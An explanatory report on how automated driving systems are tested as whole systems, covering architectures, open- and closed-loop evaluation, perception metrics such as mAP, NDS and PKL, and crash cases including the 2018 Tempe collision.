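# Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems as Whole Systems: Test Frameworks, Metrics, and the Gap Between Perception Scores and Driving Outcomes

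## What is tested when a driving system is tested as a whole

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving a vehicle while the system is engaged. Driverless taxis use one, as do a few private cars that can drive themselves in motorway traffic jams. Engineers can test parts of the system separately, for instance by counting how many of the pedestrians in stored images its software finds. They can also test the complete system in real or simulated traffic and record what the car does. Developers and regulators increasingly rely on these whole-system tests. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving, which include a shared method for validating the vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

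A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows why the two approaches can disagree. On the morning of January 23, 2026, a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, within two blocks of an elementary school, and was struck by a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo reported minor injuries to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, which opened an investigation (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo said its system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, before contact (quoted in Education Week, 2026). A detection test would count that as a success, but the event is still a collision in the crash record. Both results are correct, but they don't establish whether the car should have been going slower near a school at drop-off time.

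### Driver assistance, automated driving and the operating domain

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) divides the whole task of driving into six subtasks: steering; accelerating and braking; monitoring the surroundings; responding to objects and events; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It excludes choosing the destination. Some parts of the task happen within milliseconds, such as braking for a sudden hazard, and others over seconds, such as judging a gap or choosing a lane. Most perception benchmarks score object detection, which belongs to one of the six subtasks.

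*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The important division for testing is between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but it only assists the driver, who must supervise and stays responsible throughout under *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024), which covers such systems. Systems at levels 3 to 5, called automated driving systems, perform the complete driving task while engaged, although at level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request.

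A car with level 2 driver assistance can look identical from the next lane to one with an automated driving system (ADS), which is level 3 or higher. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, in *Levels of Automation*, gives as an example of level 2 a traffic-jam assistant that keeps its lane and its distance on a freeway while the driver watches the road. The first car approved at level 3, in Japan in November 2020, also drove itself in traffic jams, but its driver could stop watching. A test of a level 2 car is incomplete without the driver, who is there to catch what the system misses, whereas a test of an ADS has to assume that nobody will. SAE International stresses that the level describes the feature in use, not the car, so one vehicle can operate at level 2 on one road and level 3 on the next. Automatic emergency braking is outside the scale because it intervenes only for a moment,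 whereas an ADS has to avoid crashes as part of driving.

Below level 5, an ADS has to drive only within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions its makers designed it for. The Japanese car's ODD was very narrow. According to SIP-adus, the Japanese government's research programme on automated driving, the system worked only on expressways, could start only when the car was moving at under 30 km/h, and could then drive no faster than about 50 km/h. The domain was well chosen, though, because nearly half of Japan's expressway accidents involve vehicles travelling at 50 km/h or below on congested roads, according to METI, the country's industry ministry.

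Whether a test is fair depends on the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in. A robotaxi in a city has to handle pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vans every day, while a car that drives only on expressways will rarely encounter one.

### One pedestrian, two architectures

In the pedestrian example, a car is driving itself down a city street at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. Engineers call the vehicle that the system under test is driving the *ego vehicle*. Twenty metres ahead of the car, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van at the kerb. For a crossing path, the European Commission defines time to collision as the distance to the pedestrian's line of walking divided by the car's speed, which gives two seconds here. Braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs a little over 8 metres to stop. That leaves the system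 about 1.2 seconds to notice her, decide and apply the brakes.

A *modular stack* divides the work into separate stages, each with a defined output. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) deliver images, speeds and clouds of 3D points. The perception stage turns these into a list of objects, including a box at a specific position in the road labelled "pedestrian". The prediction stage uses the box, its movement over the last few frames and the map to return the paths she may follow, such as crossing the road, pausing in the lane or stepping back to the kerb. It has very few past frames to use here because the van hid her until now. The planning stage combines those paths with the route and the lane layout to produce a trajectory, which is a list of positions for the car, each with a time. The control stage converts the trajectory into brake pressure and steering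 angle.

Engineers can record every one of these handovers and score each stage separately. If the car hits the pedestrian, they can check whether the box came late, the predicted path was wrong or the plan was poor. But each stage receives only what the previous one passes on. Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a detector typically passes on just the box and the label and drops the rest of the scene. The image may clearly show that the pedestrian is looking at her phone, for example, but the later stages would not receive that information.

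An *end-to-end system* replaces the chain with one trained network. Kapse describes an early example, the 1989 system ALVINN, which fed a 30-by-32 camera image and a coarser laser image through 29 hidden units to a steering output. Modern networks are much larger but work on the same principle. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that takes in camera images, a navigation command and the car's own state, and outputs a future trajectory. Developers initially train the network mostly by imitation, adjusting it until its trajectories resemble those of expert drivers in the same situations.

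When the pedestrian steps out, the network takes in new images and outputs a trajectory that slows down. It does not have to produce a box labelled "pedestrian" in between. If the trajectory does not slow down, it is hard to say whether the network missed her, predicted that she would stop, or gave her too little weight. Japan raised this concern with the UN's working group on automated driving in October 2026. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's paper lists poor visibility into decisions, trouble reproducing behaviour and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. It proposes discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements.

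The two designs overlap. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a system end-to-end if it is trained for the final driving behaviour, even if it keeps recognisable parts. UniAD, a well-known example, has components for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all organised around the plan. Some networks produce such intermediate results only during training, to help the network learn, and developers remove them before the car drives. Others still produce them on the road, where engineers can log them. Even then, a correct detection box is weak evidence of good driving, because the trajectory may not depend on it. Guan and colleagues warn that some networks rely on the car's own speed and route and underuse the camera images.

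A tester who wants to compare the two architectures can count on only the trajectory and the car's resulting motion, because other outputs may not be available from every system.

### Open loop and closed loop

Testers judge that output in two ways. In *open-loop evaluation*, the tester uses a recording. Suppose a human drove down this street in a car full of sensors, the pedestrian stepped out, and the driver began to brake one second later and stopped 1.7 metres short of her. The tester plays the recording to the system, asks for a trajectory at the moment she appears, and measures how far it is from the human driver's path. The recording then continues from where the human was, whatever the system proposed, so a bad plan doesn't affect what happens next.

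In *closed-loop evaluation*, the system's commands move the car, in a simulator or on a real road, and its next view comes from the car's new position. If the system brakes late, the car ends up closer to the pedestrian and moving faster than the human driver ever was, and the system has to plan from there.

An open-loop score can rank a system that hits the pedestrian above one that stops in time. Suppose one system brakes with the same force as the human but 0.3 seconds later, and another brakes 0.3 seconds earlier. The late braker reaches the pedestrian's line at about 14 km/h and hits her if she is still in the way, while the early one stops nearly 5 metres short of it. If both are scored by their average distance from the human path over three seconds, the late braker is off by about 1.0 metre and the early one by about 1.3, so the late braker scores better. Yang and colleagues make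 a similar point about comfort: two trajectories can be equally far from the human's even though one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard for no reason.

Guan and colleagues trace the disagreement to the situations in which each method tests a system. Open-loop evaluation uses situations that an expert driver got into, while closed-loop evaluation uses those the system gets itself into, where a small error can make the next moment harder. Yang and colleagues give the example of a car that strays slightly from the centre of its lane and, as the deviation accumulates, ends up off the road. Training a network to imitate good drivers prepares it badly for correcting such errors, since good drivers seldom show how to recover.

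Closed-loop testing has its own weakness, because in most simulators algorithms control the other road users, whose reactions may be unstable or unrealistic. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built from recorded traffic, takes a middle course by generating the ego vehicle's view afresh at each step while everyone else repeats a recorded path. Their movements come from real traffic, but they don't react to the ego vehicle. A pedestrian would keep walking at her recorded pace even if the car were about to hit her, whereas a real one might jump back.

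### What counts as a driving outcome

The term *driving outcome* covers collisions, traffic-rule violations, progress and comfort, all of which a tester can record about a drive. How well the software detected objects and how far its path was from a human's may help to explain or predict these outcomes, but they are not outcomes themselves.

The first things to measure are the number and severity of collisions, since an impact at 6 mph is a different event from one at 17 mph. But a system can also drive badly without hitting anyone, which a test that recorded only collisions would miss. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 and reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), a summary of the regulator's filings.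 Most of the incidents on file happened after the day Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, as Claims Journal reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Progress is on the list because a car could avoid crashes simply by not moving. Guan and colleagues note that a system tuned too strongly for avoiding collisions in the short term may freeze or crawl. Comfort covers harsh braking, acceleration and steering. It also affects safety, since a car that brakes hard without reason may be hit from behind. Whether a hard stop is a fault depends on the context, as an emergency stop is appropriate for the pedestrian behind the van but not for a drifting plastic bag.

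### From module scores to the public road

The table lists the kinds of evidence about these outcomes, from the least expensive to the most direct, with the pedestrian as the test case.

| Kind of evidence | How it treats the pedestrian | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Module score | Perception software marks her in stored sensor data, and a program compares its boxes with human labels | Whether the car would have braked |
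| Recorded-drive score | The system plans a path through a recording in which she steps out | What happens once the car leaves the recorded path |
| Closed-loop simulation | A simulated pedestrian steps out and the system has to drive | Whether real sensors, brakes and people behave like the simulated ones |
| Track test | A dummy crosses in front of the real car | Every situation that nobody staged |
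| Public road | Real people step out, unannounced | How a rival system would have handled the same moment |

A developer can rerun the first two kinds overnight, on thousands of recordings, after each change to the software. Simulation takes more computing time but endangers nobody. Track testing needs a vehicle, a crew and a day for a modest number of runs. Only public-road testing gives direct evidence of what happens on public roads, but serious crashes are rare, situations do not repeat, and pedestrians who step into the road have not agreed to be part of a test. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposed UN global regulation would require virtual, track and real-world testing, plus a documented safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its use) and monitoring after the cars go on sale.

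Guan and colleagues insist that a good result in one kind of test and a good result in another are different claims. A cheap test is therefore useful only to the extent that it predicts the results of the more expensive test that follows. What it needs to predict depends on the decision being made. A developer choosing between two versions of the software needs the ranking to carry over, so that the version that wins in simulation also wins on the track. A regulator deciding whether to allow a car on the road needs the score to indicate how often the car will crash, break a rule or get stuck, because the better of two systems may still be too dangerous.

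## Why good modules can make a bad driver

A detection score is an average over every object in every frame, with each object counted separately as right or wrong. But a driving system uses the frames in order. Whether it brakes at a given moment depends on what its perception stage detected over the last second or so, how old those detections are, and how much weight the planner gives them. The average doesn't capture any of this, so a system can do well on every stage's own test and still hit someone.

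### Errors that come in runs

The same detection rate can affect driving differently depending on how the misses are spread over time. Suppose a detector working at ten frames a second finds the car ahead in 90% of frames, so it misses 20 frames in 20 seconds. If it misses every tenth frame, the tracker (the software that links detections of the same object from frame to frame) can easily fill the gaps. If it misses 20 frames in a row, it doesn't detect the car for two seconds, and an ego vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 20 metres.

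Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how perception errors affect driving in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They bypassed its perception stage and fed the rest of the system a list of simulated objects containing errors they had chosen. In one set of runs, Apollo followed another vehicle to a red light while that vehicle randomly dropped off the list. The share of runs without a collision rose until the vehicle was detected in about 75% of frames, then stayed flat. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. When the gaps were short enough, Apollo could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate.

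Even a brief loss of detection can lead to a collision. In the highway runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), failing to detect the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking by 0.6 seconds on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. These collisions happened after the vehicle was detected again, because the controller treated it as a new object.

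False detections can persist too. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a non-existent object about 25 metres ahead that stayed on the tracker's list for 19 seconds. Those 39 frames of false boxes would hardly affect the score on a large test set, but a car responding to them would brake unnecessarily.

When an object's label flickers between "vehicle" and "bicycle", the next stage, prediction, suffers. To predict where an object is going, the software needs its velocity, which it gets by comparing the object's positions over several frames. If it starts a new track each time the label changes, it loses the earlier positions and may assume that the object is standing still.

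### Answers that come too late

Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the distance a car needs to stop as

*d* = *v*²/2*a* + *vL*

where *v* is the speed, *a* is the deceleration and *L* is the latency, the time from the sensor reading to the car's response. In the example of the pedestrian behind the van, each tenth of a second of latency adds a metre to the 8 or so that the car needs for braking. A detection score computed on stored images is the same whether the network takes 50 milliseconds per image or two seconds.

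Weng and Yun tested how delay affects driving by running camera-based networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and delaying their commands without changing the networks. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the networks completed more than 91% of routes. At 200 milliseconds, they completed fewer than 9%, and between 83% and 100% of runs had a collision. In town, a 200-millisecond delay adds only two or three metres to the stopping distance, which can't explain such a large drop. Steering is a likelier cause, since each correction is meant for a position the car has already left. Commands were also less frequent at the longest delays, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Each setting was tested in only 12 runs.

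Latency also varies with the scene. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) had Autoware, another open-source driving system, change lanes in a simulator, which took 30 seconds. When they added four vehicles to the neighbouring lane, detection was as accurate as before, but the share of frames that took over 100 milliseconds to process rose from 13.8% to 23%, and a real-time system drops such frames. The tracker lost some vehicles and treated them as new when they reappeared. Without past positions, the predicted paths were poor, so the planner kept replanning, and the car stopped and never changed lanes. This was a single demonstration, but Pham and colleagues report similar outcomes in the other scenarios they tried.

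Timing only the network can hide delays elsewhere in the system. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared six driving models on board a real vehicle, with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. DriveVA, the model with the highest benchmark score, met the deadline on computing time alone, but its median time was 1.5 seconds when getting the data in and the plan out was included. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose vision-language models drive a real Toyota Corolla, which keeps moving while they compute. Even with the fastest model, the car typically travelled about 4 metres between the last image and the command based on it.

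### What the planner does with its input

A planner can rely too heavily on its input. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) searches for object lists that score almost perfectly but still make the car crash. The search starts with a simulated drive in which another vehicle disappears from the list and the car hits it. It then restores detections gradually, keeping a change only if the score rises and the car still crashes. In a left turn across traffic, the car still crashed with one missed detection, 389 correct ones and an average position error of 6 centimetres. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines the detection rate with errors in position, heading and other properties, was 0.98 out of 1.

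Such lists are probably uncommon, because small random changes to them usually prevented the crash. But they were fairly typical under a statistical model of a real detector's errors, and Sadeghi and colleagues could not work out how often they would occur on the road.

A planner can also react to objects that don't matter. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner that keeps an internal list of objects, by deleting objects from the list and measuring how far the plan moved. Objects that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence on the plan as those that could not. But in individual frames, an irrelevant object sometimes influenced the plan as much as a real hazard did. Deleting the irrelevant objects changed the usual scores on recorded drives by less than 0.1 metres, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

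Careful drivers also leave gaps in the data planners learn from, and these gaps affect braking as well as lane-keeping. A driver who brakes gently for a stopped car, at 2 metres per second squared, is doing about 6 metres per second when 10 metres away from it. A system that reacts late may still be doing 10 metres per second at that point, and must then brake at 5 metres per second squared to stop in time. Few drivers in its training data were in that position, so its next plan is less reliable. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) searched nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, for frames in which a moving car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed, and found only a handful.

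### How later stages absorb errors

A poor perception score doesn't prove that a car drives badly either. When Piazzoni and colleagues added random errors to the position of a jaywalking pedestrian, with a standard deviation of up to 12% of her distance, Apollo kept about the same clearance from her as with perfect information. Pham and colleagues found that a path predictor coped well with dropped frames because it never lost more than two in a row. Sadeghi and colleagues tuned their system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision in any scenario, before looking for errors that would.

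Other errors don't need correcting because they don't affect the planner's decision. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) distinguishes errors that change how the planner compares its options from errors that don't, and points out that when a car is moving forward, missing an obstacle behind it is far less serious than missing one in front.

Absorbing errors takes time, however. Software that waits for several frames before it accepts an object will ignore most false detections, but it will also react later to a real pedestrian. Uber's engineers faced this trade-off with their test cars in Arizona and chose to build in a delay.

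### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of those cars, a modified Volvo, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The system was driving at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data, and the timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

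| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
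| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The car was about 107 metres from her at the first detection. Braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 65 metres.

The system kept detecting the pedestrian until the crash, but each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as static and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow that lane, so neither rule allowed for someone walking across the road. The software could have predicted a crossing from her measured speed and direction, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. A test that counts any object found in the right place would have scored the perception stage well. Checking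 labels too would have caught the wrong ones, but it would not have shown that the system discarded her earlier positions with every change of label.

The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and then did nothing for a full second. Uber called this delay *action suppression*. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the delay gave the system time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over. The system also limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed, so reaching the deceleration limit took 1.4 seconds. If it could not avoid a collision within those limits, it was designed to give an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact.

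The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The design relied on the operator to handle emergencies but did not alert her when action suppression began.

Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the death, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber also simulated the crash, with revised software that identified her as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. By the time Uber resumed road testing, it had made its software keep an object's history when the label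 changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block and removed action suppression. Uber's simulation doesn't show which change would have been enough.

To test the loss of history separately, Piazzoni and colleagues gave Apollo a perfect detection of a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame and varied only the chance that the tracker would treat her as a new object. As that chance approached 50%, Apollo could no longer estimate her velocity, failed to predict that she would cross its path, and didn't brake. Frequent, brief losses had done little harm when Apollo was following another vehicle, because that vehicle was already in its path and Apollo needed only its position. For the pedestrian, it also needed to estimate where she was going.

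### Hazard information that does not reach the brakes

Uber's system had separate stages with recorded outputs, so investigators could trace the failure from stage to stage. A similar failure can happen inside a single network. Cercola and colleagues looked for it in Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and generates a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds.

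The test uses matched pairs of scenes built in CARLA. Both scenes in a pair have the same street, rendering and record of the car's motion, but one has a stationary obstacle in the lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. Any systematic difference between the plans for the two scenes must therefore come from the obstacle.

The researchers first checked whether the network registered the obstacle by training a simple linear classifier to tell scenes with an obstacle from empty ones, using only the model's internal representation of the images. The classifier achieved an AUC of 0.998, which means it would score a random obstacle scene above a random empty one 99.8% of the time. Yet 58.1% of the trajectories that Alpamayo-1.5 generated for the obstacle scenes entered the obstacle's footprint, the area of road it occupied. When the obstacle was 8 metres away, most trajectories braked, but too late.

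Some of those failures were unavoidable, since a car or truck 8 metres ahead leaves too little room to stop. To estimate how many, Cercola and colleagues used the obstacle's exact position to steer the trajectories away from it as the model generated them, without changing the network's weights. The share that entered the obstacle's footprint fell to 14.5%, all in cases where the obstacle was 8 metres ahead. The model could therefore produce the necessary braking, and it contained information about the obstacle, but that information had too little effect on the braking.

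A single plan for a frozen scene might exaggerate the problem, because a real car replans as it approaches. The model was therefore also tested in closed loop, driving through 3D reconstructions of real recorded drives. In 38 scenes with a vehicle ahead in the same lane, that vehicle either drove on as recorded or stopped. In 24 of them, the ego vehicle had to brake to avoid a collision. It slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the run in which the other vehicle drove on. It hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of the 24 scenes, but hit none of the vehicles that drove on.

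The model's plans depended mostly on how fast the car had been going. On 120 recorded clips, Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time and measured how far the planned trajectory moved. Removing the record of the car's motion changed the planned distance along the road about ten times as much as blanking out the cameras did. Some dependence is reasonable, since a planner needs the car's current speed. The cameras had relatively more influence on steering. The written reasoning had even less effect on the distance than the cameras did. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane raised the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 metres.

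These results don't show how often such a car would crash on the road. The hazards were all simulated or edited into reconstructions, and with only 24 scenes, the estimated collision rate could be anywhere from 33% to 75%. The full diagnosis covers only one model. Cercola and colleagues found something similar in Senna, a model that outputs driving decisions in words. Its decision was to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not a stopped vehicle was ahead, even though its descriptions often included the vehicle when there was one. But the two models differ in too many ways to establish a common cause. Also, even if a classifier can find the obstacle in a network's internal data, the network may not use that information.

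### What module tests are good for

Module tests are still useful because they are the quickest way to find out which part of a system to fix. When Piazzoni and colleagues placed a standing pedestrian in the middle of the road, Apollo failed even with perfect perception. This pointed to a problem in the planner that a better detector would not have fixed.

Module tests also make it practical to cover rare objects. A developer who wants to know whether a detector recognises wheelchairs, horses or fallen ladders can collect a few thousand labelled images of each and run the detector on them overnight. A closed-loop test would need a scenario for every object, with a realistic model of how it looks and moves.

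Two international standards give module tests a formal role. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers start from a whole-vehicle hazard, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian. They rate how severe it would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well people could control it. Then they derive a safety goal and divide it into requirements for individual components, which they can test separately. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design or its performance isn't good enough for the situation. The Tempe crash is largely of this second kind, since Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

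Dividing a safety goal among components works only if each component's requirement reflects what matters for driving. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception components, counts only hazardous errors, such as missing a nearby vehicle, and describes them as patterns in a drive. A similar requirement might be that a detector must never lose a pedestrian within 30 metres for more than 0.3 seconds, which a detector with an excellent average score could still fail.

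Engineers can't assign that requirement to an end-to-end system that has no detector. They can still require the whole car to stop for pedestrians and test that in closed loop, but if it fails, they can't trace the failure to any component smaller than the whole network. Retraining the network may change its behaviour in situations it used to handle well, so they have to repeat all the tests. Probes of the network's internals recover some of the missing information, but an outside tester can use them only with the developer's cooperation. The audit by Guo and colleagues also works only on planners that keep a list of objects.

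## How far perception scores predict collisions

Sadeghi and colleagues proved that a car can crash even when its detections score almost perfectly. A developer choosing between two detectors also needs to know whether the car with the higher-scoring one will usually crash less. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, ran what they describe as the first test of this. They ran the same driving software with different detectors in a simulator and counted the collisions. Cars with higher-scoring detectors collided less. How far a developer can rely on this result depends on how the scores work and which detectors the test compared.

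### From boxes to a score

A detector gives each of its boxes a confidence between 0 and 1. To compare these boxes with human-drawn ones, a scoring program needs a rule for deciding which of the detector's boxes are correct.

On nuScenes, a detection is correct if the centre of its box, seen from above, is close enough to the centre of a real object of the same class. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) lists the benchmark's four distance limits: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The Waymo Open Dataset, another large collection of recorded drives, uses overlap instead. The volume the two boxes share, divided by the volume they cover together, must reach 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. Overlap is a harder test for small objects. If a pedestrian's predicted box is half a metre wide and 0.6 metres too far to the left, it doesn't overlap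 her real box, but its centre is still within three of the four nuScenes limits.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall but tends to lower precision. The average precision for each object class is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall at every confidence level. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes and, on nuScenes, over the four distance limits.

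A planner also needs to know which way an object is facing and how fast it is moving, which mAP leaves out. The paper that introduced the dataset, *nuScenes* (2019), therefore proposed a broader score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). *GMM* (2023), a paper on detection with a single camera, gives the formula as

NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, *E*))]

where the sum runs over five average errors *E*: position (in metres), size (one minus the overlap after the program has aligned the two boxes), heading (in radians), velocity (in metres per second) and attributes (the share of wrong labels for things like whether a car is parked or moving). Half of the score comes from mAP and a tenth from each error. Take a detector with an mAP of 0.60 and errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The five terms in the sum are 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, which add up to 3.55, so the NDS is (3.00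 + 3.55)/10, or 0.655.

The formula caps each error at 1 because position, heading and velocity errors can be larger than that. As a result, a detector whose velocities are off by 1 metre per second on average gets the same velocity term as one that is off by 10. The errors cover only the objects the detector found, so missing a pedestrian lowers the recall but doesn't affect the other half of the score.

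### Two detectors with the same mAP

In a hypothetical test set with two classes, cars and pedestrians, two detectors produce no false boxes. Detector A finds every pedestrian and 90% of the cars, missing only cars parked about 45 metres away. Detector B finds every car and 90% of the pedestrians, missing only pedestrians who are stepping into the ego vehicle's path.

If a detector produces no false boxes, its precision stays at 1 until recall reaches its maximum, so its average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, equals that maximum recall. Detector A has an average precision of 0.9 for cars and 1.0 for pedestrians, and detector B has the reverse, so both have an mAP of 0.95. If their boxes are equally accurate, they also have the same NDS.

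In the example of the pedestrian behind the van, a car with detector B doesn't brake. A car with detector A brakes for her but fails to detect a parked car that is 4.5 seconds away and probably not in its lane. Detector A still has most of that time to find the parked car.

Real detectors make a mixture of such errors, but they are scored by the same rule. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) gives a similar example with false detections. A detector that always reports a non-existent object directly in front of the car gets about the same mAP as one that always reports it 30 metres behind.

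### Scores that take consequences into account

The simplest fix is to weight each object by the inverse of its distance from the ego vehicle, so a pedestrian at 10 metres counts 4.5 times as much as a car at 45 metres. This is crude, since a pedestrian on the pavement gets the same weight as one in the lane at the same distance. But it needs no extra software, and Schreier and colleagues included it in their driving test.

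Planner-centric scores use a planner to measure how much each error matters. Philion and colleagues trained a neural network on nuScenes to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds or so, given the map and the objects detected in the last two. The network divides the area around the car into cells 0.3 metres wide and assigns each cell a probability at each future moment. It runs twice on the same scene, once with the human-labelled objects and once with the detector's. The planning KL-divergence (PKL) measures how far apart the two predictions are:

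PKL = Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the probability of a cell with the labelled objects, *q* is its probability with the detected ones, and the sum runs over all cells and moments. A perfect detector scores zero.

A simplified prediction with only two outcomes, stopping or driving on, shows how the divergence separates the two detectors. The network might put the probability of stopping at 90% if the detector reports the pedestrian and at 10% if it misses her. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. Missing a distant parked car might change the probability of stopping from 90% to 89%, which gives a divergence of about 0.0005.

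PKL measures how much the plan changes, though, and a changed plan isn't always dangerous. If a false pedestrian raises the probability of stopping from 10% to 90%, the divergence is again 1.76, although an unnecessary stop is usually less serious than hitting someone.

Philion and colleagues checked PKL against human judgement by generating scenes in which it and the standard metrics disagreed about which detections were worse. People sided with PKL 79% of the time. The researchers also added artificial noise to perfect detections and found that PKL and NDS worsened together. They didn't test PKL against driving, reasoning that simulators gave biased estimates of real performance and that road tests would need a great many miles and never repeat a situation exactly.

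*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-based method that uses the planner while the car is driving to choose which parts of the image to examine closely. It inserts hypothetical objects around the car and records where one would change the planner's action. It then runs a high-resolution detector on only those parts of the image, plus the objects that the current action depends on. On three datasets, this led to the same action as running the detector on the whole image in about 98% of frames, with about a quarter of the pixels, so most of the image rarely affected what the car would do. The method also works in closed-loop braking, but its actions are judged against those the whole-image detector would have led to, so driving on counts as correct if both miss a pedestrian.

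Other scores replace the planner with formulas for crash risk. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, first presented at a conference in 2020, that multiplies a detection and tracking score by a factor for the worst collision that a missed object could cause. In one recorded scene, with the speeds raised so that a collision would follow, the detector found five of nine objects and reported no false ones, giving it 100% precision and 56% recall. One of the missed objects was a cyclist whom the collision would probably have killed, so the safety score was zero.

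The newer metric EPSM, from December 2025, grades the danger more finely. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply an object's criticality by the likely severity of a collision with it. For a vehicle on a collision course, criticality depends on the time to collision *T* in seconds:

*C* = 1/(1 + *e*^(3(*T* − 2.5)))

This gives 0.82 at two seconds and 0.01 at four. The metric estimates severity using statistical models fitted to real crashes. For pedestrians, these models use the vehicle's speed and the pedestrian's age. The worst miss then counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one. A second part of the metric scores lane detection, because a car that misjudges its lane may drift towards an object it has missed.

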